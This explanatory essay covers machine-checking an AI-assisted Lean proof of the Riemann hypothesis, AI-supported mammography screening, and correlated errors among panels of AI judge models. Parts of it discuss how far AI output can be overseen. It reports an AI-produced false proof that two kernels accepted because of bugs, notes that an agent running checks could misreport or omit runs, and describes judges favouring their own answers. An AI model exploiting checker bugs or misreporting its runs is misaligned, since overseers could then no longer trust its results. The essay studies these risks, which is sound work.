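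A proof is meant to pass every checker, so a false one gets through only if they all miss the flaw. Requiring unanimity among human judges would also block many correct verdicts. It does little harm here because people can quickly find out why a checker refused a proof. Lean4lean reached its step limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The supplied versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof because they could not handle one kind of definition in it, but a newer version of con-leche could. None of these refusals pointed to a mistake in the proof.

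### Whether the checkers were independent

Four months earlier, in July 2026, Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. Both the official kernel and nanoda accepted it, although it was invalid. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), traced this to two unrelated bugs. The official kernel never inspected one part of a certain kind of definition. An out-of-date copy of nanoda did inspect that part but failed to check a name in it, and the false proof had an expression there that this copy would accept. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI had seen a public report of the nanoda bug.

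Because the two bugs had separate causes, an honest mistake is unlikely to trigger both at once. This is weaker protection against anyone who knows about both bugs and searches for a proof that exploits them together. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. This seems to be a precaution so far, as Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* having seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to.

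The third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel. Carneiro had written it in a different language, but he had ported the part with the bug from the official code.

Lawrence Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that extra checkers are worth the trouble. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and compared the practice to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. Two days later, de Moura reported some evidence in favour of extra checkers. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, had used a cybersecurity AI to look for more mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught every mistake the AI found. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from proofs that anyone had believed, so Paulson's point about the past still holds. But AI has made such searches much easier, so the past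 record may understate what a second checker is worth now.

Breitner's con-leche instead comes with a proof that whatever it accepts has a consistent interpretation in set theory, so no programming mistake in its own code can let a contradiction through. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) acknowledges that this guarantee assumes set theory is consistent, that the official kernel checked the proof behind it, and that the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could contain a bug. Con-ron, the Rust translation, was made to address the last risk. It uses a different compiler, which is very unlikely to have the same bug.

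Claude helped to find the proof and wrote one of the programs that checked it. It also helped Sutherland run his checks, through Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate set of checks that Michael Rubinstein ran at the University of Waterloo, also using Claude Code. If Claude had only read the proof three times and approved it each time, the second and third approvals would have added little to the first.

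Claude Code started the checkers and recorded their results, but its opinion of the proof played no part in these checks. If it had recorded a false result, the next person to run the same program would have found out. Sutherland published the export, the logs and the commands for repeating the work, along with digital fingerprints that reveal any change to the files. Using Claude Code makes Sutherland's page somewhat weaker evidence on its own, since an agent could misreport or omit a run. It hardly weakens the overall case, because dozens of people compiled the library and people outside Anthropic wrote nanoda and lean4lean.

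All the checkers take Mathlib's definitions as given, so they share one possible source of error. If the formal statement had not matched the Riemann hypothesis, they would all still have accepted the proof.

### What people still have to do

Somebody therefore has to read the statement. Alpöge's release proves five theorems, and Artificial Wasteland counts nineteen lines of code that state them. Three of the five extend the hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. Their wording comes from the release, so it has not had the years of scrutiny that Mathlib's statement has had. Small details in that wording matter. Two of the three cover only points whose real part is greater than 0. They would be false if they also covered points whose real part is 0, because some of these functions have zeros there.

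The statements of other theorems take far more reading to check. The AI company Axiom recently announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Xena reports that its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library, and that the writer has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully. Axiom's proof is itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, because a wrongly defined group would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But it is odd to rely on a proof as evidence that the statement being proved is the right one.

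People also want to know why a theorem is true. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. They say the AI proofs have not yet done this. Someone who accepts this definition can still accept that the hypothesis is true, because the checks establish that without providing insight. But mathematicians who know only that a result holds cannot easily adapt the ideas in its proof to other problems, and for now they would have to go back to the AI for that.

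Work on understanding the proof began at once. Within five days Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, had rewritten it in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of its original length, and six kernels accepted the new version. Rubinstein is writing a guide in the style of ordinary number theory with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen simpler claims, none of which the guide itself proves in full yet.

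A readable account like this needs its own checking, because the Lean proof does not show that the account is correct. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the equations of fluid flow, with a written version and a Lean version. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written argument. An AI that has to turn a written proof into Lean succeeds once Lean accepts the result, even if the AI changed the argument, for example by repairing or avoiding a faulty step. The theorem is then proved, but readers of the written version may be learning an argument that does not work. Alpöge avoided this problem by releasing no written proof.

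### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts together, about 45% of them with Lean code. The company has since withdrawn three of the manuscripts without Lean code because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that Lean's kernel would catch but a tired reader might miss.

Xena counts 290 theorems that come with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had said only that the code accompanied the paper. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" and looked no further would have overestimated how much had been checked.

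For many of the manuscripts, nobody had worked through all four questions by mid-November, although Xena saw no reason to expect failures. Within a day, dozens of people had volunteered to check the Riemann proof, because the problem is famous and, as Maier points out, Alpöge is a serious number theorist. Reputation therefore still influences which proofs people check, even when it doesn't affect the result.

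The stronger the check on a proof, the less it matters who wrote it, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that one in a thousand claimed proofs from unknown amateurs is correct, compared with half of those from a leading expert. A language model reads each proof and approves 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. After its approval, the amateur's proof is still less than 1% likely to be correct, while the expert's is 90% likely. Now suppose that a set of kernels accepts every correct proof and only one wrong proof in a million. After they accept it, the amateur's proof is 99.9% likely to be correct and the expert's is almost certain. Who wrote the proof then makes almost no difference, even if the author is an AI that nobody trusts. Kit Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, likewise considers Lean a far more stringent test than asking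 another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

Few questions allow a check this strong. The claim must be precise enough for a machine to read, and fixed rules must settle whether the support for it is sufficient. Much of mathematics does not meet these conditions, since a kernel cannot check whether a theorem is important or an explanation is clear. A report that a scan shows no cancer has no list of steps to verify, and people can find out whether it was right only by doing more tests or by waiting.

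## Breast-cancer screening when AI replaces a second reader

If a radiologist sees something suspicious on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests, and a biopsy can settle whether she has cancer. If the radiologist sees nothing, a cancer that was already there may be diagnosed later. Screening programmes record both outcomes, so they can measure how often a human or AI reader is wrong.

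In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, a practice called *double reading*. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a pooled analysis of earlier studies in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading did, or one extra cancer for roughly every 2,300 second readings. Each extra cancer found matters enormously to the woman concerned, but finding it takes a lot of skilled work, and radiologists are scarce in many countries.

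Screening programmes handle disagreement between readers in different ways. At the British centre in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a third radiologist makes the final decision when the first two differ. German clinics may use a consensus conference or an arbitrator, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In the Swedish region of Skåne, a reader can refer a difficult scan to a meeting where two radiologists review it and decide together. The second reader there also sees the first reader's assessment, so their opinions are less independent than if each had read the scan blind.

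### How the MASAI trial worked

Skåne was the setting for the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two arrangements. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe what happened in the other group:

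1. An AI system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Its settings were meant to put about a tenth of scans at each score, but only 7.2% of the scans in the trial scored 10.
2. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read each scan that scored 10.
3. The readers could see the score from the start. On scans scoring 8 to 10 the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the readers first examined the scan without the marks and then switched them on.
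4. The readers decided whether to recall the woman or refer the scan to a consensus meeting. They had instructions to recall women whose scans were in the top 1% for risk, unless the alarm was obviously false.

Sixteen radiologists read all the scans, and before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read. The AI determined how many radiologists would read each woman's scan, but it could not recall her or clear her.

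### What the trial found

The main measure was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some have grown since the scan, and others were already visible on it. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

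Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table combines these results with the earlier counts from Hernström and colleagues and the number of interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
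|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Sensitivity* here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, which was 338 out of 420 in the AI group. *Specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom the readers cleared. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

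The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are reasonably compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Before the trial began, the researchers had decided to count the AI arrangement as "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The upper limit of 18% is just inside that margin, so the arrangement met the standard.

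The result does not establish that the arrangement reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1, the value for no difference. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 82 against 93 about 41% of the time. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. Lund University announced the results with the words "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is accurate for these women, but another clinic that adopts the method cannot count on the same reduction.

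The 20% margin is partly a value judgement. At the control group's rate, 20% more interval cancers would mean about one more for every 2,800 women screened. Lång and colleagues chose the margin by considering missed cancers and reading workload together. Others might reasonably have tolerated more or fewer missed cancers, and the trial's data could not show who was right.

The evidence that the AI group's readers found more cancers at screening is much firmer. They found 29% more (confidence interval 9% to 51%). But finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some would never have caused harm. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 might have been found at a later screening, perhaps at a more dangerous stage, or might never have caused harm. The types of cancer are somewhat reassuring, since 53 of the extra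 76 were invasive and there was no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive kind that is most likely to be harmless. Sensitivity has the same weakness, because finding a harmless cancer raises it.

### How far anyone has tested AI alone

At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the trial did not test AI without a human reader. It also removed most of the second readings and gave the remaining readers help from an AI at the same time. Removing second readings may have caused some cancers to be missed while the AI's help found a larger number, so the result does not show that a second radiologist adds nothing.

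Lång and colleagues also showed readers the AI's scores in order to influence their readings, so the AI was not an independent second opinion. They expected a radiologist who knew that a scan was low-risk to raise fewer false alarms, and one who knew that it was high-risk to miss fewer cancers. This works well when the score is right, but a wrong score weakens two checks. If a scan contains a cancer but scores 3, it gets no second reader, and the only reader starts out expecting it to be normal.

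In an earlier Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist and the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and the AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). It classes both as non-inferior. But "AI alone" means that the AI was the only first reader, because scans it flagged went to a consensus conference where radiologists could still reject the flag.

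A Spanish study came closer to giving AI the final say on normal scans. The AI clears low-risk mammograms, and radiologists read only the remaining third or so. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that detection rose by 15% and recalls by nearly as much. Radiologists also read all the scans in the usual way for comparison, so no woman depended on the AI's all-clear. That design is sensible for a first test, but it cannot show how radiologists would behave, or what patients would accept, if nobody read the scans the AI cleared.

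A larger trial in England will test AI as a direct replacement for the second reader. It launched in November 2026 and should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It will run at 30 screening sites, according to Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026). In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

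### Whether adding a person to an AI improves accuracy

Radiologists in MASAI often disagreed with the AI, and their decisions stood. In the first 80,000 women, the AI put 490 scans in its highest-risk group. The radiologists recalled 189 of those women, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling the other 301 would have increased recalls in the AI group by about a third. The radiologists spared many women an unnecessary recall, though they may also have dismissed some real cancers.

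The British study *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested what happens when people settle such disagreements, using past scans from 50,000 women whose later health was known. The researchers replaced the second reader with an AI and gave 22 radiologists the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. After arbitration, the human and AI pair was no worse than two humans, within a margin of 5%. The arbitrators corrected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also lost some of its early detection by overruling it on some women whose cancers were diagnosed only between screenings or at the next round.

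These studies concern one task. The usual starting point for evidence across many tasks is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts, people working with an AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person often lowered performance, which fits the earlier arithmetic on judges of unequal ability. Most of the systems in those experiments predate generative AI, so the finding may be out of date.

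The earlier review's finding has held up so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). That gap was 0.23 in the 2024 review.

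The second comparison rests on only 171 results, because few experiments also measure the AI alone. It is also demanding, because it uses whichever performer turned out better in each experiment, whereas a hospital has to choose beforehand and may not know which that will be. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one clinic. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the new review, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. They used a model from a different family for a larger audit, but acknowledge that different model families may still make similar errors.

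Combinations did better when the person and the AI divided the work, such as by taking different sub-tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for future experiments, because the studies with divided work may have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests why MASAI went well when many laboratory combinations disappoint. In a typical experiment, a person looks at an AI's answer and decides whether to change it. In MASAI, the AI also decided which mammograms a second radiologist would read, and it was measurably good at this.

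A human check may be worth having even when the AI's first opinion is worse than a radiologist's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* studied radiologists who read scans second, after either an AI or another radiologist. Their odds of overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. The AI was less accurate than the human first readers (80.8% against 85.0%), and the second readers' corrections did not fully make up for this, so the final decisions were also less accurate when the AI went first. The study was small, and 95 of its 220 women had cancer, whereas fewer than one scan in a hundred shows cancer in ordinary screening.

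Other doctors have done much worse at catching an AI's mistakes. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, reports a trial in which physicians with 20 hours of AI training were right 76% of the time when some of a language model's advice was faulty, compared with 90% in the control group. Finding the flaw in a fluent recommendation after reading it is probably harder than what a radiologist does, who can form an opinion from the scan before seeing the AI's marks.

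### Loss of skill among the people who check

A human check is useful only while the people doing it can still judge without the AI. The first prominent evidence that they might lose this ability came from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths that could turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, discusses a 2025 Polish study in which Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics began using it for other patients. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% after.

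The fall is large, but the study was not a randomised trial. Patients who had colonoscopies without AI in the later period may have differed from earlier patients, and other things at the clinics may also have changed.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of 13 doctors over 5,013 colonoscopies. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away.

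| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more growths with the AI's help. Their later figure of 36.3% is weak evidence of lasting improvement, because most of the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for which doctor performed each colonoscopy. The doctors who had found the most growths from the start performed a larger share of the colonoscopies in the last stage. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed at any stage. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither gained nor lost skill.

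This weakens the Polish finding but does not refute it. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last stage. The AI also made no clear difference to the experienced doctors while they had it, so they may never have depended on it. Any decline in skill could well depend on how much the AI helps and how long people use it, and neither study followed doctors through many years of routine use.

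The MASAI trial could not have shown much loss of skill in radiologists. They rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read scans with or without AI, so they kept reading without it in about half their sessions throughout the trial. If a programme uses AI for everyone, its radiologists lose that practice and also read far fewer scans. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening. Lång and colleagues, who ran the trial, warn that evidence of safety could lead radiologists to rely on the AI too much over time.

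Screening programmes could keep radiologists in practice by running some sessions without AI, and compare the results with later diagnoses to see whether the radiologists were getting worse. This would use some of the time that the AI saves, and radiologists might miss some cancers if they do worse without it, so a programme would need to decide how much human skill it wants to preserve and for what purpose. Skill at reading scans without AI matters most if the AI fails, or if the scans change in a way that its developers did not foresee.

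The second possibility is plausible. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the AI found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, with slightly more false alarms. Both figures are lower than MASAI's partly because the researchers counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. New scans at 12 sites differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold at which the AI flags a case, and a clinic without its own record of correct answers might not have noticed the need to do so.

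### Where a second reader does the most good

MASAI's AI group had far fewer second readings than the control group and did no worse. Scans from the first 80,000 women, about half of them in the AI group, show why this was possible.

| AI risk score | Scans | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found at screening | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
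| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

A scan that scored 10 was more than 70 times as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis as one that scored lower. When every scan is read twice, most second readings go to scans that are very unlikely to show cancer. Fewer checks, concentrated where the risk is highest, can therefore work as well as a larger number spread evenly, provided the risk can be predicted.

Researchers in Norway have proposed going further, by having an AI read every scan first and a radiologist read only the high-risk ones. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes the researchers' analysis of 30,724 past examinations, in which this approach would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. MASAI's arrangement saves less work, but gives a radiologist the chance to notice a cancer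 that the AI has scored too low.

That chance matters because the table counts only cancers that somebody found. If a scan scored 2 and its only reader also missed the cancer, the table leaves that cancer out. In earlier studies of the same AI, scans that scored 10 contained 87–90% of the cancers found at screening, but only 45% of the interval cancers. More than half of the cancers that screening had missed were therefore in scans that would now get a single reader. The best evidence that single reading did no great harm is the overall interval cancer rate, which took more than two years to collect.

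The result also comes from one version of one product, used on one make of mammography machine with mostly experienced radiologists. Transpara's developer does not share its code, and a software update could change which scans get a second reader. Lång and colleagues plan to keep the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run new versions on them and compare the scores with the known outcomes. Researchers could then detect an update that sorts those scans badly, but not a change in newer scans.

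To catch that as well, a programme could send a random sample of low-scoring scans to a second radiologist who cannot see the score. The sample would have to be large. At the rate in MASAI, a 5% sample of the scans scoring 1 to 9 from 40,000 women would contain about two of the cancers that a first reader finds, which is too few to reveal anything. A 5% sample from a national programme that screens a million women a year would contain about 45.

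## Panels of AI judges that make the same mistakes

Radiologists are scarce, so a second human opinion on every scan is expensive. Additional AI opinions cost very little, but they help only if the judges make different mistakes, and AIs often make the same ones. Software engineers found this problem forty years ago in programs written by people.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Engineers sometimes use *N-version programming* when a software failure would be unacceptable. Several programmers write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system acts on the output that most of them produce. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely fail on the same input.

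*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

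Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so that independent failures would have produced. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Programs from both universities shared the same faults, so copying does not explain them. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is not quite true once a computer rounds the numbers. Others remembered only one of the two angles, 0° and 180°, at which three points lie on a straight line. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

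Voting among three programs would still have been much safer than relying on a typical single program, but far less safe than if their failures had been independent. A typical program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while two or more programs in a randomly chosen trio failed together on about 37, as calculated from the published failure counts. With independent failures, the trio's figure would have been about one. Any of the six programs that never failed would have done better than a trio, but nobody could have known beforehand which six they were.

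Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one program they had studied, and said that N-version programming might still be worthwhile. Some of its supporters disputed the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults and concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would not have made shared failures much rarer. N-version programming was always expensive, but according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), AI has made programs so cheap to write that people have begun experimenting with the method again.

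### How a judge model works, and where it goes wrong

A *judge model* is a language model that grades answers, usually ones another AI wrote. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) describes three common arrangements. The judge can rate one answer by itself, check it against a reference answer supplied by a person, or choose the better of two answers. Developers use these verdicts to score models on benchmarks, select training data and reward models during training. Getting the same number of verdicts from people would be slow and expensive.

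Irrelevant details can change a judge's verdict. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its verdict 32% of the time when it was shown the same two answers in the opposite order. MiniMax-M2.7, a much more accurate judge, did so 14.7% of the time. Bias towards answers padded with empty text also fell as the judges got better, but didn't disappear.

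Many studies have also found that judges prefer their own answers. This is harder to measure, because a good model's answers may deserve its high marks. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts only how much more a judge favours its own inferior answer than an equally poor answer from a similar model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the raw scores that ten recent models gave to themselves and to others. Three models scored themselves significantly higher and two significantly lower, but the apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

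*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found some self-preference, meaning that a judge favors its own answers, in every judge it tested on medical answers, though the size depended on the measure. One judge, Terra, gave its own answers lower marks than other judges gave them, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers because it marked the competing answers even lower. Self-preference is probably real in some models and tasks, but comparing raw scores is poor evidence for it.

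Using a different model as the judge does not remove the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges favoured other models from their own family (the same developer or line), and even unrelated models that behaved similarly. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Each model also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which gave a rough measure of its ability. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller sibling, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the sibling scored lower on the multiple-choice version, with 41% against the Llama model's 51%.

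Across all nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's own got higher marks, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This can happen even if judges don't favor models for being similar to them. A judge that would give the same wrong answer as another model will mark that answer as right, so models that share the judge's mistakes get credit for them.

A panel of AI judges from several companies can dilute the quirks of any one model, since each member's favourites get only one vote in three or one in nine. Verga and colleagues proposed such a panel in 2024, with three small models in place of one large judge, and panels have since become common. How well a panel catches one member's mistakes depends on how often the other members make the same ones.

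### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each of the three main tests used 1,000 items. In two of them, the judges read a pair of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A pair might be "A woman is walking her dog in the rain" and "The woman is outdoors". In the third test, they chose which of two hypotheses better explained some observations. Each item already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

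Kohli then calculated the correlation, φ, between the errors of each pair of judges. It is 0 if the two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always go wrong on the same items. The average over all pairs in the first test was 0.391.

A formula from survey research turns this average into an *effective number of votes*. A pollster learns less from nine members of one household than from nine strangers, because people who live together often think alike. In statistical terms, the average of *k* independent answers has a variance of 1/*k* times that of a single answer. If the answers have an average correlation of φ, the variance is larger, at (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k* times that of a single answer. The effective number of votes is the number of independent answers that would give the same variance:

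n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For Kohli's panel, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or 2.18 independent votes. Adding judges with the same average correlation hardly helps. Five judges already provide 1.95, and as *k* grows, the result approaches 1/φ, about 2.6 here, so even a thousand judges would provide fewer than three independent votes.

Kohli also estimated how accurate the panel would have been if the judges' errors had been independent. In a simulation, each judge kept its real error rates but voted independently of the others. Kohli measured those rates separately for items with different levels of agreement among people. The table includes a fourth test, RewardBench, in which the judges chose the better of two answers and the correct choice was fixed in advance.

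| Test | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Panel with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (explanations) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (better answer) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel never clearly beat its best member, and on SNLI it did 6.5 points worse. On MNLI, removing any one of six judges would have made the panel more accurate. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes, such as weighting accurate judges more heavily, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's real accuracy and the simulated figure. The one exception was an unstable method that helped on one test and hurt on another.

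Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they would be if the judges made their errors independently. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Unanimous verdicts from nine independent judges of this quality would be wrong only about once in 5,000. Disagreement was still informative, because the panel's accuracy fell to 63.1% on the items that divided it. Having a person check those items would catch many of the panel's mistakes, but not the 29 on which all nine judges agreed.

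One reason for caution about these results is that picking the best judge requires an answer key. The best judge on MNLI (Qwen3-32B) was not the best on SNLI (Claude Sonnet 4.5), so anyone without a record of right answers might easily pick a judge that does worse than the panel.

The "correct" label in the first three tests was only the most common human opinion. When people were divided, a model that chose the second most common label may not have made a mistake. But the judges' errors were just as closely related on RewardBench, which does not have this problem.

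The judges may also have failed on the same items because those items are hard for everybody, as happened with Knight and Leveson's programmers. When Kohli sorted the MNLI items by how much people disagreed about them, that disagreement explained at most 13.5% of the gap. But the items that are hard for language models may not be the ones people disagree about, so shared difficulty could explain more of the lost accuracy, though explaining the loss would not reduce it.

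Human panels seem to do better. Kohli estimates that ten people would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on these tests, roughly twice as many as the nine models. This estimate is probably too high. Kohli drew ten labels at random for each item from the pool of a hundred, so the simulated people lacked the lasting habits and blind spots that real people have. The same pool of labels also determined which answer was correct.

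Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the three main tests with 32 models. On Kohli's measure, this panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes, slightly less than Kohli's panel of nine. Li and colleagues also measured how well the panel reproduced the range of human opinion, which matters when a question has no single right answer. If 60% of people choose one label and 30% another, an ideal panel would split the same way. The 32 models matched the human split about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would have. A different panel of 32, which judged whether online comments were toxic, matched the human split about as well as one and a half people.

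### Better models share more of their mistakes

A much larger study suggests that Kohli's panel was not just an unlucky selection. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the 71-model leaderboard, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. On the 349-model leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

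Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, had more mistakes in common. Two accurate models also shared more of their mistakes than two poor ones, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models using another measure, which compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance given their accuracy.

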